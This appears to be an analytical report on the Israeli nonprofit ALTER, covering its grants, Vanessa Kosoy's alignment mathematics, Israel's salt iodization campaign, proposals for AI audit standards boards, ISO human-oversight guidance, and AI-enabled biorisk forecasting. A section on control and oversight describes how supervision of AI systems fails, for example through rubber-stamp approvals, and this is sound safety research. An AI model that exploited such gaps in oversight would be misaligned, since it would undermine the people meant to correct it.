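| 2021 | Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund | $5,000 | Legal and accounting costs |
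| 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | $70,000 | Manheim's salary for six months and start-up work |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $320,000 | Operations, policy work and conferences; about two-thirds returned |
| 2022 | Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $400,000 | General support |
| 2023 | Lightspeed Grants | $316,900 | Learning-theoretic research |
| 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $23,000 | General expenses, then learning-theoretic research |

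The forum entry's totals agree with this list, though its figure of over $150,000 for ALTER from effective altruism's own funds seems to include an $80,000 grant made to Manheim before ALTER incorporated. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) records that grant as funding for research on AI risk.

### From grants to contracts

The two grants of 2023 formed a single award of $339,900, a total the Survival and Flourishing Fund also lists. The award helped the organisation less than its size suggests, because the Lightspeed share, 93% of the money, was only for mathematical research. That left $23,000 towards everything else. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* names Tallinn as the programme's main funder, so one donor probably provided most of the grant money that ALTER had been able to keep.

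In 2024 Manheim turned to contract work. ALTER took a contract with RAND, his former employer, for research on biological risk and AI. It also became a subcontractor on a British government research programme, which paid for Kosoy's employment and a little of Manheim's time as a manager. Contract income came with fewer restrictions than grants, and ALTER could use it for lobbying, which its grants did not allow.

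It still applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund that year. It received a small advance grant, which the fund makes to some applicants before its main decisions, but nothing in the main round. ALTER told its readers that the fund had more good applications than money. One grantor added that Israel was not a priority country, and another said that organisations with several priorities were harder to evaluate. Manheim called the second reason "unfortunate" and said the first reflected a slight misunderstanding, since ALTER's policy work was almost entirely international and only its work developing researchers was mainly Israeli.

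He answered the point about Israel well but had little answer to the other point. The fund asks several recommenders to estimate how much good each applicant would do with each additional amount of money. In describing its 2022 round, it said that this method favours projects that excite at least one recommender. An organisation that works on salt, treaties, technical standards and pure mathematics may interest every recommender a little but excite none of them.

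In December 2024, ALTER expected almost all of its 2025 income to come from contracts, and it did not know whether they would continue past October. In mid-2025 it announced its next grants, which were only for AI policy, from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, and two Survival and Flourishing Fund grantors (ALTER, 2025). It used its contract income, which it could spend freely, for work in other areas.

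ALTER's finances looked more secure in the most recent account, from mid-2026. It described itself as tentatively funded through the end of 2028, provided that it could finalise new grants. Most of that money would come from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and from matching grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. However, the RAND work had ended, so ALTER lost a source of money that it could spend on lobbying and other work outside AI policy.

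### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Much of the 2023 award went to Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical programme for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Researchers mostly study this by training systems and testing how they behave. Kosoy wants a theory of learning agents precise enough to prove, under stated assumptions, how such a system will behave.

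Learning theorists often measure an agent by its regret, the difference between the reward it got and the reward it could have got with full knowledge of its surroundings from the start. In an invented example, a machine chooses between two levers every day for 100 days. Lever A always gives 1 point. Lever B gives either 2 points every day or nothing, and the machine has no information about which. It should try B on the first day to find out. If B gives 2 points, the machine stays with it and has no regret. If B gives nothing, the machine switches to A and ends with 99 points instead of 100, a regret of 1.

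Now suppose that a bad lever B breaks the machine permanently. If the machine tries B on day 1, its regret is 0 when B is good but 100 when B is bad. If it never tries B, its regret is 0 when B is bad but 100 when B is good, because it ends with 100 when it could have had 200. If it first tries B on day 51, its regret is 50 in both cases. Whichever day it picks, the two regrets add up to 100, so no fixed plan can guarantee a small regret, however long the machine runs.

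Kosoy calls such irreversible steps traps. They are common in the real world, so any theory in which an agent learns from its mistakes has a serious gap if it can't handle them. When ALTER offered a prize for work on the agenda, traps were among the eligible topics. One suggested approach was to start the agent with a way of acting known to be safe and improve on it. In the example, that would mean pulling lever A until the machine had some other evidence about B. Finding the best plan is also computationally intractable in general, so Kosoy suggested studying simpler plans that use limited memory.

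ALTER's list also included a mathematical definition of intelligence and formal models of how a machine could learn what someone values. Another line of research, infra-Bayesianism, deals with a learner whose hypotheses are all simpler than the world it is in. Manheim had illustrated the same difficulty with poker. The learner can leave part of the world unspecified and choose the action that does best if that part turns out badly.

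ALTER first tried to add people to this work in 2022, when it hired the mathematician Vadim Weinstein with the FTX grant made for the purpose. Within months it had to look for other money to pay him. In January 2023 Manheim was "excited about potential progress", but by June he wrote that the hire had not been as successful as hoped. He didn't say what Weinstein had produced, but the planned remedies suggest what went wrong: Kosoy would give future researchers more guidance, and would hire people only once she understood what they intended to do. ALTER also wanted a research manager but had no money for one.

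The prize was a second way of recruiting. Kosoy offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution submitted before October 2023. She would pick three finalists, and a panel would then score each one out of 16. If nobody reached 12, there would be no main prize. In ALTER's announcement, Kosoy wrote that her main reason for the contest was to hire people, and that one advantage was finding researchers who could work with minimal guidance. That is in some tension with the lesson from Weinstein's time, although a contest does show what people can do before they are hired. ALTER did not report a winner in its updates after the deadline.

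The work then moved out of ALTER in stages. In late 2023, supporters set up a separate American project under Ashgro, a charity that handles money and administration for small research groups, and the project hired Gergely Szucs. By then, more than 100 people had told ALTER they were interested in mathematical alignment. Alex Appel joined the American project the next year. In May 2024, ALTER (2024) still described the results as promising directions with "no additional concrete outputs".

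The British contract, from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency's Safeguarded AI programme, gave the group firmer support. Ashgro held the contract, Kosoy led the research, and ALTER employed her as a subcontractor. By mid-2025 the team was a separate organisation, now called CoRAL. Szucs had left to pursue other interests. Appel had presented a paper at the Conference on Learning Theory, and a leading machine learning journal was about to publish one based on Kosoy's master's thesis. Acceptance by these venues is good outside evidence that the mathematics is sound and interesting, but it is much less certain that the work will make any actual AI system safer. CoRAL had funding until about the end of 2027, and ALTER still handled Kosoy's salary and some of the administration.

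### Iodine in table salt

ALTER has always treated salt iodization, which is unrelated to AI, as a side project. The brain needs iodine to develop, and too little during pregnancy and infancy can damage it permanently. UNICEF, cited by eJewishPhilanthropy, calls iodine deficiency the leading cause of preventable brain damage in children. More than 90% of people worldwide use iodized salt, often because the law requires it, but Israel has no such law. Shops there sell iodized salt, but it costs more than plain salt and few buyers know why they might want it. The country's iodine deficiency is among the worst in the world.

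In June 2023 ALTER estimated that the deficiency lowers the IQ of the median child born in Israel by 4 points. It published no calculation with the figure. UNICEF's general statement supports the existence of the problem but not its size. Four points would move a child from the middle of the population to about the 40th percentile. That is a large effect to claim for an ordinary child rather than one with a severe deficiency, so there is reason to be cautious about the estimate until someone shows how ALTER reached it.

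Adding iodine costs around two cents per child per year, so the programme would probably be worth having even if the true loss were a tenth of ALTER's estimate. A better estimate is worth little if it would not change the decision, by the test in Manheim's own dissertation.

Getting the government to act was much harder than making the case. Manheim and Tobolsky started the project in 2022 with several other people and groups. By mid-2023 the salt manufacturer had indicated its support, but the Health Ministry had not made the matter a priority. Later that year the war took up almost all the government's attention. ALTER used some of its contract income to pay a political lobbyist, and on 23 December 2024 members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, introduced a bill with several co-sponsors. Manheim also valued the campaign because it gave him access to lawmakers he would not otherwise have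 met.

By July 2025, when Manheim was due to speak about salt at a Knesset meeting, both the health and industry ministries had signalled support for universal iodization. Later that year, by ALTER's account, the Health Ministry committed to requiring iodine in table salt by regulation. It sent the text to the regulatory authority while officials worked on how to announce the change, monitor it and deal with its effect on prices. In his update, Manheim credited ALTER with getting the commitment. Its campaign may well have helped, but no outside account shows how much, and the ministries had their own reasons to act.

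In mid-2026 the regulation was still under review, and the next step was to publish it for public comment. Manheim called the project a "nominal success" and had no date for when iodine would become compulsory.

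## Work on AI standards and AI-enabled biological risk

On Manifund, a website that funds charitable projects, Manheim describes himself as ALTER's founder and head of research and policy. He is also a visiting lecturer at the Technion and advises several organisations, including the Effective Institutions Project. In mid-2026, ALTER still described AI policy and standards as its main focus.

Manheim expects AI to become much more capable and is not confident that anyone will be able to control it. In a philosophical paper he submitted to a journal in 2025, he argued that many supposed limits on AI are unlikely to last and that philosophers should take seriously the possibility that alignment has no solution. He took part in the 2023 debate about pausing AI development, and in 2026 he supported a public statement on AI at DoNotAccept.ai. Most of his recent policy work, however, concerns how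 outsiders can check a company's safety claims and what it takes for a person to be in charge of an AI system.

### A board to set audit standards

In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025), Manheim, Martin and colleagues proposed an independent body to write and keep revising standards for AI audits. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against rules that neither they nor the company wrote, but the many proposed AI audits have no equivalent source of rules.

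Much of their case rests on how quickly AI systems change. In less than a year, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's underlying model and then added the ability to handle images. An audit standard written for the first version would have been badly out of date by the end of 2023. A model can also become more dangerous without changing, because someone else releases a tool that people can combine with it. Once test questions become public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not.

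Manheim and his co-authors did not trust companies to audit themselves or set their own standards. They wrote that it would be "farcical" for a business to refuse an outside financial audit because its own checks were good enough, or to set its own accounting standards. They also worried about audits during development, because a developer can treat the auditor's findings as a list of repairs, fix each fault and then publish a clean result. They wanted auditors to report the original faults as well, since a company that built an unsafe system once may do so again. They also thought auditors should be suspicious of a company that had not found any safety failures itself.

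They objected to relying on government because agencies revise rules slowly and each country writes its own. A fixed legal limit can also become a target, as Goodhart's law would suggest. If the law caps a model's score on some risk scale, and reducing the score costs money, a company has a reason to stop reducing it once it falls just below the cap.

The board would set auditing methods, while regulators would still decide what companies must do. In the paper's example, an auditor could establish whether a developer trained its model on copyrighted books and what it did to exclude them, but lawmakers would decide whether such training should be legal.

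Manheim and his co-authors did not draw up a membership list. They wanted developers, auditors, regulators and the public to have a continuing part in the board's work, including people whom AI systems had harmed. The board would write standards for three kinds of audit:

- audits of an AI system's basic safety, ethics and transparency;
- audits of the company's management, which might include surveys of its staff about safety;
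- audits of particular uses, so that a model designing dental implants would face stricter checks than one designing objects for a game.

The founders would have to settle the board's funding and structure, and whether it should also accredit auditors or run tests itself.

The proposal is unclear about the board's power. It recommends in one section that audits provide facts and not impose requirements, but in a later one that standard-setters define tests a model must pass, with development or release halted if it fails. A board can publish methods without formal authority, but it could not halt a release unless a law or contract gave it that power.

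Other writers want more compulsion. Farley and Lansang (2025) called for professional auditors to carry out audits that the government requires and oversees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an institution that could accredit auditors, withdraw their credentials and fine them for serious violations. Neither is a direct reply to Manheim, but the history of accounting gives them some support. He and his co-authors often cite the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private American body that writes the rules for company accounts, but a different organisation oversees the auditors of American public companies. Congress created it in 2002, after Enron and other scandals had shown that the profession was not policing itself well enough.

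The problem the paper describes persists. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, found that more than half of the documents it covered did not specify the auditor's role, and about two-thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals. But existing bodies have begun to address parts of the problem. In July 2025, Britain's national standards body published guidance for firms that assess how companies manage AI, aiming to protect customers from a "wild west" of unchecked providers (BSI, 2025).

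There is little evidence that the paper has influenced anyone powerful. In mid-2026 ALTER cited language models' estimate of a 40% chance that the paper had "directly or indirectly" informed a recent proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. A model can compare the two texts, but the comparison doesn't show how Hassabis and his staff arrived at theirs. Similarity is weak evidence of influence, because anyone designing an AI watchdog is likely to look at accounting, aviation and nuclear power.

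Language models also tend to favour the answer a question suggests, and ALTER's update does not give the question's wording or name the models. Even at face value, 40% means the paper probably had no such influence. A citation, an early draft or a statement from someone involved would be much better evidence.

### Oversight and control

Laws and company policies often promise "human oversight" of AI without explaining what the human will be able to do. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025), Manheim and Aidan Homewood tried to make this promise more precise. Homewood works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in London.

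They define control as technical or operational measures, taken before or while a system runs, that prevent failures. Oversight either takes place afterwards or belongs to management and policy. It is meant to detect failures, repair the damage or give people reasons to avoid future failures. Some oversight is preventive, such as testing a model before release, but it depends on control because it works only if somebody can then act on what the test finds.

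| Method | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Technical control | Software keeps a system within fixed limits | The designers did not foresee a situation |
| Human control | A person must approve each decision | The person lacks the time or knowledge to judge |
| Active oversight | Testers attack a model before its release | Nobody thinks to test for the failure that matters |
| Passive oversight | A bank finds and reverses a fraudulent payment | Someone finds the harm too late to undo it |

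Suppose a lender's software rejects loan applications and an employee must confirm every rejection. If 1,200 arrive in an eight-hour day, the employee has 24 seconds for each. If the software also gives no reasons, the employee can do little except confirm them. The lender can truthfully say that a human approves every decision, though the human has no real influence on any of them. Manheim and Homewood say such people are there to "check a box".

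Effective supervision can also fail when a system is used differently. A self-driving car may be safe in heavy rain because a passenger can take the wheel. If the owner starts using the same car, with the same software, to send children to school alone, no passenger can take over.

The paper calls on developers to state, for each method of supervision, which risk it addresses, what the human does, what conditions it needs, how it could fail and when someone will review it. It also suggests a crude measure for use when nothing better is available: the share of cases the method covers, times the share of failures it detects in those cases, times the share of detected failures that someone corrects. With invented figures of 90%, 50% and 80%, the result is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36%, so a company could advertise 90% coverage while almost two-thirds of failures went uncorrected.

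Finally, they offer a five-level scale for judging developers. At the lowest level, a team has not defined its risks, and they dismiss any controls it claims to have as "safety-washing". At the highest, a team publishes its risks and safeguards before even internal use and keeps watching for new risks. They adapted the scale from Microsoft's Responsible AI Maturity Model, a slightly awkward choice because Manheim and his audit co-authors had called such company frameworks "clear attempts to sidestep regulatory scrutiny" a few months earlier. The new version partly addresses that complaint, because a team cannot reach the upper levels without public documentation.

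A text adventure game may carry so little extra risk that a developer can reasonably do without supervision. In other cases, supervision is impossible because software can act too fast for a person to react, or because even experienced programmers often cannot foresee the effects of a change to a large program. Manheim and Homewood warned against treating either control or oversight as sufficient for advanced systems that may fail in ways nobody has imagined.

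Manheim made a stronger claim when he announced the paper on the forum LessWrong, in a post titled *No, We're Not Getting Meaningful Oversight of AI*. He wrote that where meaningful oversight is possible, "it isn't present". When a reader asked whether he meant only that companies fail to catch bad behaviour before it happens, Manheim replied that the problem was wider, and that basically nobody provides sufficient oversight for almost any application of AI, or at least nobody makes clear how they do it. For the most advanced models, developers cannot even list the failures a human should watch for.

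The paper does not establish that oversight is generally absent, because it reviews earlier writing and does not survey companies. A company might supervise a system well without publishing the details. Manheim answers that the company should have to explain itself, which is a sensible rule for regulators but not evidence of missing oversight.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which reports fieldwork on AI agents in a computational biology laboratory, divides the subject differently from Manheim. It lists control as one of four components of effective oversight, along with understanding the system, observing what it does and intervening in time. Manheim and Homewood would class some of this as control. Both accounts require a person who understands the system and can act in time, so their practical advice is similar. But the different vocabulary could cause trouble in a contract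 or a law if one party promises "oversight" in the weaker sense and another expects the stronger.

### How voluntary standards gain legal weight

Manheim wrote the paper partly to influence a standard. In 2024 he became a co-author of ISO/IEC 42105, voluntary guidance on human oversight of AI developed jointly by two international standards organisations. ALTER admitted at the time that the process was very slow and that the risk might be outpacing it.

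Voluntary standards can become binding when customers write them into contracts or regulators adopt them. Laws also often tell organisations to follow "best practice" without defining it. ALTER pointed out in 2025 that a published standard can then become the minimum that a court or regulator expects. If a hospital's AI system harms a patient, for example, lawyers may ask why the hospital ignored international guidance. *Role of Standards*, by the US government agency NTIA, gives the possibility that standards will become binding as a reason to involve more experts and affected groups in drafting them.

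Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people supervising high-risk AI systems be able to understand a system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its outputs and stop it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) includes ISO/IEC 42105 among the standards that could guide checks of companies' compliance.

However, standards from Europe's own standards bodies have more direct legal effect in Europe. Under the Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard can presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. VDE, a German engineering association, says the plan is to give this status to a European standard that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* also includes a draft on human oversight alone. The international guidance may influence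 these texts, but Manheim's work on it does not by itself determine what European law will require.

The ISO/IEC (2025) draft covers "human control and monitoring of AI systems" and calls the two together human oversight. Manheim and Homewood's terms differ: they call the combination "supervision" and distinguish oversight from control. Manheim has put more weight on the practical point that an organisation can't meet the standard just by assigning someone to be "in the loop".

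National standards bodies received the draft in November 2025, and ISO/IEC gathered comments until the following February. Manheim attended the committee's meeting in Singapore in April. By mid-2026 the text had reached the final draft stage, the last before publication. Publication was targeted for late 2026, but by early December there was no sign that the standard had come out.

He has also worked on related documents. For one on the risks of generative AI, ALTER pressed the drafters to include loss of control and bioterrorism among the risks organisations should consider. For another, on reliability, it wanted them to state clearly what tests cannot show. Manheim also took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as an individual expert, and argued for outside auditors. He and Homewood later complained that the code did not define oversight either.

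ALTER joined an AI safety consortium run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2024. Manheim worked mainly on chemical and biological risks and gave a presentation on how sophisticated attackers might use AI. ALTER hoped to inform companies and encourage better testing, but did not expect NIST to impose rules. The change of president in 2025 slowed the consortium. Members can share most of the work only with one another, so outsiders have little basis for judging ALTER's contribution.

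### Agreeing on how to test AI

In early 2026, Evals-Consensus, a loose alliance of researchers and organisations, set out to find out what experts agree makes a good test, because an audit standard is of little use without such agreement. Manheim spent a large part of his time on the project, mainly helping with its methods, contacts and fundraising. Irving Torres managed the coalition, and Andrea Loehr led a systematic review of existing research.

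The project used a Delphi process, in which experts rate a list of statements separately, receive a summary of the ratings and the reasons behind them, and can revise their answers over further rounds. Because nobody has to argue in a meeting, a famous or forceful expert has less influence on the others. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) described the project as effectively preregistered, meaning that the organisers set out their method before collecting the answers. Doing so makes it harder to change the rules afterwards to get a preferred result.

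By June the project had issued its first guidance, after a public consultation. According to *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the guidance recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining and using evaluations and for reporting their results. Individuals and organisations from around the world signed an accompanying statement.

In mid-2026 the team was still writing the paper with the detailed Delphi results. Those details matter because a recommendation that almost everyone supported deserves more confidence than one that barely passed. Even strong agreement would show only what the chosen experts believe, and they could all be making the same mistake. Manheim presents the project as a way to show where experts agree and disagree, which is a more modest aim than finding the right way to test AI.

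### Forecasting AI's role in pathogen design

Manheim's contract with RAND ran from 2024 until the first half of 2026. The work started slowly, and much of it was confidential. In October 2025, RAND published his study of AI and pathogen design, which used two panels of experts to look ahead to about 2027.

The study's forecast is limited because it relies on the panels' informed opinions rather than experiments. The panels also had to guess how quickly AI models would improve, which forecasters have often got wrong.

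In the audit paper, Manheim and his co-authors wrote that some kinds of AI-enabled bioterrorism were implausible at the time, but that safeguards would probably have to be in place before anyone could show that such attacks had become possible. By that reasoning, even a reassuring forecast for the next two years would not justify waiting, because laws and monitoring systems can take longer than that to set up.

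The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026) cited controlled trials in which people with modest scientific training made significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had an advanced AI model. It also concluded that screening of synthetic DNA orders, a safeguard used for over two decades, was becoming inadequate. The trials measured plans, not laboratory success, and helping a novice plan differs from designing a pathogen. They are a reason for concern about AI and biological weapons in general, but they do not directly test the panels' forecast.

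A separate RAND report in August set out nine ways to counter people and groups that might use AI to make and release a biological weapon. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) said the report described AI-enabled bioweapons as a potentially catastrophic but manageable risk.

ALTER had already said in 2025 that it would concentrate on practical defences such as DNA screening, protective equipment and better disease monitoring, because other organisations were turning a decade of ideas about extreme biological risks into engineering projects. In mid-2026 it also reported early international discussions about safety standards for cloud laboratories, which run experiments remotely for customers.

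### The Biological Weapons Convention

Manheim presented the pathogen study on 10 December 2025 at a side event during a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons. Israel has never joined the treaty, and ALTER would like it to do so.

The effort to bring Israel into the treaty has made little visible progress. In mid-2024 it was on hold because of the war. ALTER argued that the upheaval made a significant change in Israel's position more likely over the next few years, but gave no detailed reason. That December Manheim went to Geneva for the annual meeting of the treaty's members, which failed because the members could not find anyone to chair it. The meeting was suspended for most of the day, and he used the time to ask delegates and others what stood in the way of Israel's joining. Such conversations may eventually help, but the decision belongs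 to the Israeli government, which has many other security concerns.

Changing Israel's own rules may be easier. Manheim has talked with officials about updating the country's biosecurity laws and has spoken about misuse of AI at a seminar of the Health Ministry's council on research into dangerous disease agents. By mid-2026 the war had put much of this on hold too.

### Looking for diseases nobody expects

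An ordinary laboratory test checks for a particular disease, so a doctor has to suspect that disease before ordering the test. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with known organisms, so it can detect an unexpected or previously unknown virus. This partly solves the problem, raised in Manheim's dissertation, of choosing what to monitor before an outbreak.

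ALTER has studied how a network of Israeli hospitals could use the method on patients' samples. Isabel Meusel led two papers on this work. A health security conference in Australia accepted the first, on the costs, for June 2024. The second, on building the network, was out by mid-2026. The design builds on ThreatNet, an earlier proposal for such a system. ALTER thinks Israel would be a good place for a pilot because it is small and has advanced hospitals and plenty of expertise in analysing genomes.

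How early a network detects a new disease depends heavily on how many patients it samples. To use invented figures, if it sequences samples from 2% of the people who catch the disease, the chance that it has sampled at least one of the first n cases is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 150 cases. If it sequences only 0.5%, it needs about 600 cases. In a fast outbreak, the difference might be a week or two. Detection would take longer in practice, because laboratories need time to process samples and can miss an infection. An earlier warning is worth paying for only if officials would act on it.
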